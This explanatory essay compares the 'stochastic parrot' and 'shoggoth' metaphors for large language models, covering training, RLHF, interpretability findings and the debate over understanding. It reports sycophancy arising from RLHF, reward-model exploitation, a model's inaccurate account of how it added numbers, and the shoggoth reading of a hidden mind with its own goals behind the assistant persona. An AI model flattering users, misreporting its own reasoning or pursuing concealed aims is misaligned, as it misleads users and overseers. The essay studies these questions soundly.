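# Shoggoth and stochastic parrot: two rival metaphors for large language models

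## How a chatbot is trained

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a large language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without reference to their meaning. A drawing from December 2022 depicted the same technology as a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. This image represents something alien behind a friendly mask.

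A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on LLMs. People disagree about the two metaphors partly because they are thinking of different stages of training, or of models from different years.

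### Predicting the next token

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Vocabularies typically hold between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Until recently, LLMs miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because the word reaches the network as a few numbered tokens rather than as ten letters.

Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) uses the prompt "The study found that" as an example. A model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the other 78% thinly over thousands of others.

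The program that runs the model then chooses the next token by picking a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose "participants" covers the range from 0 to 0.08, "women" from there to 0.14, "men" up to 0.19 and "students" up to 0.22, with other tokens covering the rest. If the number is 0.11, the next token is "women". The program adds it to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for what follows "The study found that women". These steps repeat until the program draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. "Stochastic" refers to this draw and means random, in the sense of following probabilities.

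Why not always take the likeliest token? The physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, reports that this gives flat prose that sometimes repeats itself word for word, while an occasional lower-ranked choice reads better. He adds that no theory stands behind this. People tried it and it worked. The setting that controls how adventurous the draw is goes by the name of temperature, τ. The network's last layer gives each token i a score zᵢ, and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the step from scores to probabilities in a form that comes to this:

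pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as the network computed them. Setting τ to 0.5 squares each one before rescaling, which favours the front-runner, and setting it to 2 takes square roots, which evens them out. Suppose the program also discards everything except the top four candidates, a common precaution against nonsense. The chances in the example then become, in round figures:

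| Candidate | Network's figure | Top four only, τ = 1 | Top four only, τ = 0.5 | Top four only, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| participants | 8% | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| women | 6% | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| men | 5% | 23% | 19% | 24% |
| students | 3% | 14% | 7% | 19% |

The network has to estimate probabilities for word sequences that nobody has ever written, because there is too little text to count how often each possible sequence occurs. English has about 40,000 reasonably common words, which make 1.6 billion possible pairs and 60 trillion possible triples, while the web has perhaps a few hundred billion words. Wolfram notes that there are more possible 20-word fragments than particles in the universe.

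That rules out one crude reading of the parrot image, that a model only repeats what it has seen. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) argues that if a web search for a model's exact phrases finds nothing, the model is doing more than regurgitating. The paper concludes that current LLMs are "more than 'stochastic parrots'". This check works against the claim that models only copy, but less well against Bender and colleagues, whose definition already allows for new combinations of old forms.

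### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developers feed the network documents, mostly from the web, and at each position it has to predict the next token. The right answer is the token that comes next in the document, so nobody needs to label anything. If that token is "women" and the network gave it a probability of 6%, the network's error, or loss, is −ln 0.06, about 2.8. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. If the probability rose to 10%, the loss would be 2.3. Krishnamurthy puts the amount of training text at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. Dolma, one of the few such collections open to inspection, has three trillion, and 85% of it is web pages from the archive Common Crawl.

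The network turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into that vector, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "I deposited money at the". During training, the network learns how much weight to give earlier tokens; no one programs this in.

The result is a base model, which continues documents. It answers people only by accident or when the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares GPT-3, the company's best-known base model, with InstructGPT, a version of it with further training. Both got the same prompt, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3's continuation began "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests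 about relativity, the big bang and evolution, like a worksheet. InstructGPT's began "People went to the moon". Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3 was guessing the pattern of text "on a random webpage".

The journalist Kelsey Piper ran a similar test for the article *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). She gave GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, the words "who was the president in 1880". It continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued the text as if the instruction were also part of some old document.

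Turning such a system into an assistant took OpenAI three further steps, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, lay out in detail:

- Fine-tuning on examples. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. The objective is still next-token prediction, only now on text that shows someone doing as asked.
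- A reward model. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From these a separate network learned to give any answer a single number, higher for answers that people would prefer.
- Reinforcement learning. The model produced answers to some 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model limited how far it could exploit flaws in the scoring.

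The ranking, the reward model and the reinforcement learning are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should only use information from a supplied text, InstructGPT gave made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

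RLHF, though, trains a model to give answers that particular people approve of, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Barolo also traces sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, to this stage.

Fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. One result in Ouyang and colleagues' paper fits that view. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The small amount of fine-tuning makes the shoggoth drawing plausible, since a little training seems to have put a polite surface on a very large text predictor. But it doesn't prove that the change was shallow, because fine-tuning of this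 sort can alter every parameter in the network.

A chatbot's software formats the conversation like a theatre script, with tags showing who is speaking, and passes the whole script to the model at every turn. The model continues the script with the assistant's next line, so Shanahan and Singler describe it as playing a part. Fine-tuning and RLHF make a helpful character, called the assistant persona, the default.

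### Training on checkable answers

RLHF needs people, or a network that imitates their judgement, but in mathematics and programming a program can do the scoring. In one small open-source example that Krishnamurthy describes, a model writes several solutions to a school maths problem. The program extracts the final number from each and gives the solution 1 for a correct number and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It leaves less room for pleasing a judge without solving the problem, but it is no use for creative writing or good manners, where no program can check the answer.

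Models that go through this training write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This helps because the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation behind each token, and a hard problem needs more computation than one or two tokens allow. Each written step adds further passes through the network, and later steps can use the results of earlier ones. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent "reasoning model".

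Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the parrot metaphor suited earlier LLMs but does not fit reasoning models, because these models, unlike parrots, test lines of thought, correct themselves and gain information from their own output. They still consider this reasoning brittle and not grounded in the world.

Piper, in The Argument, calls the description "next-token predictor" misleading because prediction is only the first step of training and nearly all the intelligent behaviour comes from later steps. A reader replied that every LLM predicts the next token at every stage, and that fine-tuning merely shifts the probabilities. The reader is right about the output step, since the model still scores the possible tokens, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. But training changes what the probabilities represent. In a base model, 6% for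 "women" is an estimate of how text like this tends to continue. After reinforcement learning, that probability has been tuned to earn reward and no longer reports the statistics of any existing body of text. Piper's claim about where the intelligence comes from is less well supported. OpenAI described fine-tuning as "unlocking" abilities the base model already had, which is evidence against the claim, at least for the models of 2022.

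### The models of 2021, 2022 and 2026

The phrase "stochastic parrot" was aimed at what is now called a base model. The parrot paper, published in March 2021, discussed pretrained predictors, including BERT (340 million parameters), GPT-3 (175 billion) and Switch-C (1.6 trillion). BERT fills in missing words from the context on both sides and was not meant for writing text. Researchers fine-tuned such models for single tasks like classification. An early InstructGPT had been in limited use since January 2021, but the paper's list of recent models does not include it.

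Example-based fine-tuning and RLHF were already in commercial use when the shoggoth was drawn. InstructGPT became OpenAI's default offering in January 2022. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported its release as a free public demo on 30 November. The drawing followed within a month, so its maker could base it on a model with an assistant persona. Reasoning models came two years later.

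The models of 2026 have gone through all of these stages and do more than chat. Many accept images, which a separate encoder turns into vectors that go into the sequence alongside those for the text. They also use tools. If a user asks for the weather in Vienna, the model writes a short structured request, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. When software repeats this cycle until a task is done, the system is called an agent.

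Piper got her own copy of GPT-2 this way. She asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in ordinary English to find a base model that would run on her laptop, and had one within five minutes. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), a paper on LLMs as "alien minds", cites this result.

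### Three separate questions

When people discuss the parrot and shoggoth metaphors, they tend to conflate how a model produces text, whether it understands that text, and whether it is dangerous.

How a chatbot produces text is largely known at the level of the steps above, but those steps do not settle whether it understands anything. Bender and colleagues deny that it does. They argue that the training data contain only the forms of language and give no access to meaning. This argument does not depend on the random draw, and one can dispute it while agreeing on every detail of the mechanism. Kempt and Lavie make a related distinction between what kind of thing a system is and how good it is. In their view, machine language may differ in kind from human language without being worse.

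Systems can do serious harm even if, as Bender and colleagues believe, they understand nothing. In one case they list, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after ordinary translation software had turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Kempt and Lavie worry that people who hear "parrot" will underrate the technology and see less need to regulate it. The shoggoth can mislead in the opposite direction, since a system can be very strange and do no harm. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the image serves mainly to demean the systems, and that the people who use it mostly feel threatened by them, rightly or not.

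## Stochastic parrot: the claim that models handle form without meaning

The parrot metaphor takes up one short passage of a long paper. Bender and colleagues asked in their subtitle whether language models can be too big, and most of their answer concerns the costs of bigger models and the people they harm.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" starts with the energy and money that large models require. One training procedure it cites, which included an automated search for the best network design, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The paper asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives to suffer the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. It then argues that web text used for training overrepresents younger people and richer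 countries, that models pick up the prejudices in it, and that the collections have grown too large to document. It recommends collecting only as much text as a project can afford to document.

Bender and colleagues also worried about wasted research. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT, and many researchers were measuring how well such models did on tests of language understanding. They thought the models passed by exploiting accidental cues in the tests, so the field learned little about understanding from the scores. Finally, they worried that generated text could mislead readers. An extremist group, for example, could have GPT-3 write as a conspiracy theorist and fill a recruitment forum with posts that seemed to come from many like-minded people.

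According to *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview with Bender (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Google fired Gebru and Mitchell (who signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") because it was alarmed by the paper. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken its security rules.

### Form, meaning and an octopus

In section 6.1, Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. The argument behind the definition runs like this:

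1. A language pairs forms with meanings. The forms are the sounds, letters and words. The meanings depend on communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to bring about in a listener.
2. The training data contain only the forms.
3. So a model's text has no basis in communicative intent, in a model of the world or in a model of the reader's state of mind.
4. Any coherence in the text therefore comes from the reader. People understand one another by guessing at beliefs and intentions, and they do it automatically, even when no one is there to have any.

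Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had argued for the first two steps a year earlier, using a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but over time it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

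The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it went. The octopus can get by with general praise, which A will take as sincere. But it can't build the catapult or discuss its faults, because it has no idea what rope or a coconut is. And when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

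In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges calls the reasoning circular. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E stands for expressions and I for communicative intents, and they require the intents to concern something outside language. Text supplies only E, so the conclusion follows from the definition and no experiment could count against it. Other theories of meaning give a different answer. The distributional theory holds that a word's meaning lies at least partly in the words that occur around it, which training text records. Gyges adds that people learn abstract subjects such as group theory without physical contact with the things those subjects describe.

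The charge of circularity applies less to the octopus story than to the definition, because the story also contains the prediction that a learner with only text will fail when someone needs practical help with physical objects. That prediction turned out to be wrong. Gyges cites an early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained on text alone. When testers asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and putting the laptop on top.

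The statement that training data contain only forms is also less accurate than it was. Bender and Koller themselves made an exception for a collection of Java programs that came with tests of what each program should do, which they said would give a learner "partial grounding". Reinforcement learning on checkable answers now provides that kind of feedback on a huge scale, and many models train on images as well. Salvaggio (2026), who defends the parrot paper, replies that a chatbot with access to a railway timetable still receives the state of the train as more text. That is true, but the timetable changes when the train is late, and whether a program passes its test doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. Gyges is right that defenders must either limit the claim to systems "trained on string prediction tasks", as the 2021 paper does, in which case it barely applies to the chatbots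 of 2026, or offer a new argument that covers those chatbots.

People who use the phrase today may mean either of two things. On the strong reading, surface statistics (which tokens tend to occur near which others, and in what order) explain everything a model does. On the weak reading, the text has no speaker who intends something by it and will answer for it. Experiments can test the strong reading but have little bearing on the weak one.

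### Sums that nobody has written down

Arithmetic also rules out the crudest version of the strong reading, that a model looks up its answers in memory. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers. A large training set has perhaps 20 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³. Even if every token were a complete worked sum, the training text would cover only one pair in 4 × 10²⁶. A model that reliably adds 20-digit numbers must compute the answers.

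Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network approximates the total. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two combine to give 95. The network has memorised the addition table for single digits, but it also applies the table where nobody has posed a sum. The same component was active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which isn't what they had observed.

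None of this would trouble Bender and colleagues much, since their definition does not depend on recall. A pocket calculator also adds 20-digit numbers, and nobody credits it with understanding. Arithmetic is more of a problem for the 2020 paper by Bender and Koller. According to a reader's comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the paper claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

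### Looking for a world model

The claim that language models, like calculators, have no internal picture of anything is empirical, and researchers began to test it soon after the parrot paper appeared.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network on about 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, each written as a list of moves, without ever showing it a board or the rules. Only 0.01% of the trained network's top predictions were illegal moves. The researchers then trained a second network, a "probe", to work out from the first one's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with roughly a quarter of the time when they used an untrained network. The first network still might not have been using this information, so the researchers changed its internal activity to represent a board with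 one piece flipped. Its predicted moves changed to fit the altered position.

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict strings, so it meets the 2021 definition of a language model. It shows that a system trained only on forms can still have a model of what the forms describe. But Othello is a tiny world in which a list of moves completely determines the state of the board, whereas ordinary text describes its world with gaps, errors and lies.

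Anthropic's 2025 study of rhyme also used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. The researchers had it complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" before the model had written any of that line. A system that picked each word without regard to later ones would not select a rhyme until it had written most of the line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the component for the rhyme sound. The researchers also took 25 poems and artificially activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage. In 70% of cases the model ended its line with that word, often restructuring the whole sentence to do so.

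That is hard to reconcile with the word "haphazardly". It is weaker evidence that the network has a model of the world, since the network represented only a word in advance. Another experiment from the same study provides stronger evidence. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that largely the same internal components handled the ideas of smallness and oppositeness in all three languages. When they replaced the components for "small" with those for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. The three prompts have almost no forms in common, so something other than form must connect them.

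Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the strong reading directly. They described invented languages to five models without giving examples, and designed the rules so that a correct answer would be very improbable in ordinary text. They collected 50 outputs per model for each rule. Searches of eight large collections of training text turned up almost nothing resembling the tasks.

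One group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The researchers first asked for an ordinary story, then asked for one again with the rare pairs listed in the prompt. Finally, they said these pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third requests should give similar results. The table shows the median share of rare pairs in the output.

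| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama (base model) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen's low figure with reasoning on is misleading, because its output included long working notes in English. Without the notes it was 62.9%.

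In a second group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark the added verb with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all five models chose verbs further apart in meaning than they had without that instruction.

Translation between two invented languages was the hardest kind of task. In one task the ending "-qw" marked the past in the first language and the future in the second, so copying it gave the wrong tense. All five models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. Another translation task had about 17 rules, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning on had a median score of 0.65 and sometimes got the answer exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

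Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong reading fails even for base models, which goes a bit far. Llama was the only base model they tested, and in the story task its results for the new language were statistically indistinguishable from those for mere exposure to the letter pairs. It did better on the verbs and the easier translation, so there is some evidence against the strong reading, but that evidence is weakest for the kind of system the parrot paper was about. The evidence is strong for the other models tested, which are well behind the best of late 2026. The sharp drop on the hardest translation also supports a modest version of the parrot idea, that familiar wording still strongly influences what models produce.

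### Proofs that a program checks

Bender and colleagues write that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". This is a good point about much of what chatbots produce. Someone who reads an essay or a message of condolence assumes it has a purpose and fills in the gaps without noticing.

A formal proof leaves no gaps to fill. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, and so probably impractical. The release included a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.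 On 18 October OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), a Lean version followed a day later.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. After that, a reader's generosity makes no difference, because the program either accepts the proof or rejects it. Chance also doesn't produce a long proof in which every step is valid, which counts against Bender's claim in the October 2024 interview *Unsafe AI for Education* that when a model's output happens to be true or useful, "that's by chance".

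A defender of the parrot metaphor can reasonably reply that Lean itself handles only form, so machine-checked proofs may be the one kind of text for which form is enough. The defender can add that the proofs do not show that a model connects words to coconuts or bears, and that reinforcement learning had taken the models well beyond string prediction. But this reply concedes a lot, because if manipulating form can settle famous open problems, then "it only manipulates form" is no longer a reason to expect little from a system. Gyges goes further and argues that the objects of mathematics are themselves formal structures, so the distinction between form and meaning breaks down there.

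### No speaker behind the text

A model may have an internal map of some part of the world and still mean nothing by what it writes. Salvaggio considers this the central point and describes stochastic parrots as systems that produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. He concedes that training text is full of people sharing their thoughts, but argues that a model picks up only the traces this leaves in the wording. He finds it harder to accept that language models have no model of the reader's state of mind, because RLHF is an industrial effort to fit text to an imagined reader.

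In a footnote, the 2021 paper proposes testing for communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. The test is useful for deciding whom to trust or hold liable. It is an odd test of what goes on inside a model, since a company could accept liability for its chatbot without changing any of the model's parameters. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, which separates seven claims made under the one label, comes to a similar view. It treats most of the empirical claims as dead or dying, but calls the claim about accountability "caged, rather than killed". Engineering cannot refute the accountability claim, but that claim concerns the standing society gives a system, so it cannot show that the system is unable to reason.

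Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote the paper, have since explained what they meant. Mitchell published a post in 2026 titled *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that she applies the phrase to language models but not to "AI systems". The distinction matters now that chatbots come with tools and other software. She also defends the phrase as a guard against the habit of inferring a human-like mind from human-like text. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term "AI" altogether, arguing that it does not refer to any coherent set of technologies.

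Bender says in *Unsafe AI for Education* that the metaphor was meant to show vividly that models handle only the form of language. She regrets the noun, because real parrots undoubtedly have some kind of inner life, and prefers the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding. She recalls that she and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice" with this part of the paper. In late 2020, most people used language models as components, for instance to choose the most likely of several transcriptions of a recording, and worries about machine-written text were mostly about the future.

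*On Flocks*, a post on Salvaggio's website, argues that the metaphor never implied the models were useless. It says that serious critics have always been concerned with costs, labour and accountability, and that none of these objections depends on the technology failing. This describes most of the 2021 paper fairly, but it fits the paper's definition of a stochastic parrot less well, because the definition also denies that the text has any basis in a model of the world. Bender's remark about chance shows that she has not retreated to the weak reading either.

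The best-known reply to the metaphor came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender took this as an attempt to diminish people so that machines would look more impressive, and her slides from 2025 (Bender) follow the question "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" with definitions of dehumanisation. As a linguist, she answers that people always encounter form and meaning together. Someone who hears a sentence in a language they know is already guessing what the speaker wanted to convey. Altman's joke does not show that a chatbot wants to convey anything, but it does raise a difficulty for the strong reading of the metaphor. If people also predict the next word, as some of their language processing may well do, then prediction alone cannot rule out understanding.

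## Shoggoth: the claim that something alien lies behind the mask

Bender and colleagues deny that there is anyone behind a model's text. People who call models shoggoths think there is something behind it, or at least that a chatbot's politeness is a poor guide to the system that produces it.

Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a short novel that H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931 and published in 1936. Explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of the Old Ones, aliens who settled on Earth long before humans existed, and work out their history from carvings on the walls. The Old Ones made shoggoths as slaves for heavy work. They were blobs of jelly about fifteen feet across that grew whatever limbs and organs their masters ordered by hypnotic suggestion. Over millions of years they developed unstable minds of their own and rebelled. The Old Ones put down the revolt, but the shoggoths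 outlived them and still roam the tunnels, imitating their makers' voices. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay on the story, points out that Lovecraft gives the rebels no motive. The essay compares their revolt to the malfunction of a badly calibrated machine.

The drawing began as a reply on Twitter, now X. On 30 December 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, the user @lovetheusers wrote that humans "can't accept the truth about GPT-3" and had therefore modified it to be understandable. @TetraspaceWest replied with a crude black-and-white picture of two nearly identical tentacled creatures. The left one is labelled "GPT-3", and the right one is labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and wears a small smiley-face mask. Tetraspace wanted a recognisable shorthand for "something inhuman and incomprehensible".

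### How the drawing spread

Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, traced the history of the comparison through posts on X that mentioned both shoggoths and AI. Their cleaned dataset had 1,271 posts and 630 images from February 2014 to January 2024. The comparison is older than the drawing. In June 2015 someone leaked a picture made with the technique behind DeepDream, Google's tool for visualising neural networks. It showed a slug-like mass of animal parts, and a Reddit user asked "it created Shoggoth?" People mostly used the word for pictures that AI systems had made until December 2022, when Tetraspace applied it to the model itself.

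New versions followed quickly. In mid-January 2023 @repligate gave the masked creature a speech bubble saying that it simply exhibits the behaviours its creators engineered into it. On 5 February @anthrupad posted a much more elaborate drawing that also serves as a diagram of training. The huge body is labelled "unsupervised learning", meaning pretraining. A pink human face growing out of it is "supervised fine-tuning", and a yellow smiley is "RLHF (cherry on top)". The relative sizes of the parts are consistent with the small share of computing power used to fine-tune InstructGPT. Later that month Elon Musk posted a version that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it.

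Goujon and Ricci found that people used the shoggoth image both to explain how training works and to show that they belonged to a community that follows AI closely. Fans also put it on mugs and made soft toys of it. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that many people believe something alien lies behind the mask.

### Simulators

The most influential interpretation of the drawing came from an earlier essay, "Simulators", which a writer known as Janus published on LessWrong in September 2022. Janus argued that GPT models simulate how a text would continue, much as the laws of physics determine how events unfold. Earlier writers on AI risk had instead expected an agent with its own goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. In Janus's view, the model produces characters in the text but is not any of them. In one of the essay's examples, a user asked GPT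 a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a clever one, because the model was now continuing a different text.

In January 2023 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander applied this idea to ChatGPT on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, under headings about the maskless and masked shoggoths. He had assumed that RLHF turned a simulator into something that actually answers questions. He now thought ChatGPT was still simulating, but always the same character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. He thought it would say it was Darth Vader if its trainers had rewarded it for saying so.

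Alexander also considers the possibility that the danger lies in the mask rather than the shoggoth, the reverse of the drawing's usual moral. A pure simulator may be harmless because it has no goals, while a simulated character can have goals and pursue them.

### Three readings of the image

Many people who use the image mean only that the base model is strange and that nobody understands it well. Tetraspace's reason for choosing a shoggoth fits this reading. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture for a course on post-training, Lambert says the meme is now less about RLHF than about how little we understand these models. His examples include "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of several odd tokens that made models behave bizarrely. This reading is easy to defend because it is so modest, and surprises like that support it. It would no longer be convincing if researchers could explain and predict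 what models do.

Others use the metaphor to mean that a single hidden mind with its own goals is behind the mask. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this view without endorsing it. On this view, the model plays the assistant for inscrutable reasons of its own and could stop in extreme circumstances. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, tweeted "can I please speak to the shoggoth", a LessWrong commenter worried that people would take it in this sense. Good evidence for a hidden mind would be a goal that the model keeps whichever character it plays, and pursues even when this conflicts with the character's goals. If the model shows no consistent aims outside its role, that is evidence against a hidden mind.

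It is also possible that there is no real identity behind the masks, only more masks. In March 2023 the LessWrong user Robert_AIZI asked whether anyone had evidence of a "real identity" in the model, or whether it "could just be a pile of masks". RogerDearnaley replied that he had always assumed the latter, and that this was why the shoggoth had so many eyes. The essayist Gwern objected that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must do the acting. That is true, but a process can produce characters without having aims of its own, as Janus's comparison with physics illustrates. This reading gains support if the model builds the assistant from the same internal parts it uses to represent the people and fictional characters in its training text. Finding aims that belong to no character would count against it.

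### How much RLHF changes

Both creatures in the drawing have the same body, so the image relies on RLHF leaving most of the model as it was. The usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, lends this some support:

average of r(x, y) − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The divergence D measures how far the two have moved apart:

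D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], summed over all answers y

It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the earlier model.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a polite one with a reward of 1 and a rude one with a reward of 0. The earlier model gives the polite answer 20% of the time, and β is 0.5.

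| Chance of the polite answer | Average reward | Divergence | Reward − 0.5 × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 65% (the best available) | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

A model that always gives the polite answer scores no better than the original model. The best score comes from multiplying each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescaling the results so they sum to 1. The polite answer gets 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and the rude one gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which rescale to probabilities of about 65% and 35%.

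So RLHF of this kind reweights answers that the earlier model could already give. An answer whose probability is exactly zero stays at zero. But the size of the change depends on β. With β at 0.1, the polite answer rises from 20% to 99.98%, and an answer that started at one in a million would reach about 2%.

None of this is evidence for a hidden mind. The objective compares only the probabilities of answers, so a network with secret aims would score the same as one without them if both gave each answer the same probability. Keeping the network close to the earlier model can preserve a hidden mind only if the earlier model had one.

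When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the line as if it were part of the code in a programming notebook instead of writing a poem, much as a base model would. This behaviour suggests that the mask is thin. The researchers nevertheless count it against a strong hidden-mind view, because outside its role the model usually shows no more sign of coherent goals than a base model does.

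They also found an exception when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message that promised a simple probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request for a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the more pleasant task across 50 versions of the test, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. RLHF and the other later training had therefore changed how the model writes the user's lines as well as the assistant's. A believer in a hidden mind can say that the network itself has acquired preferences, but they are the assistant's preferences, and an aversion to poisoning a city is not alien.

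### Narrow training, broad hostility

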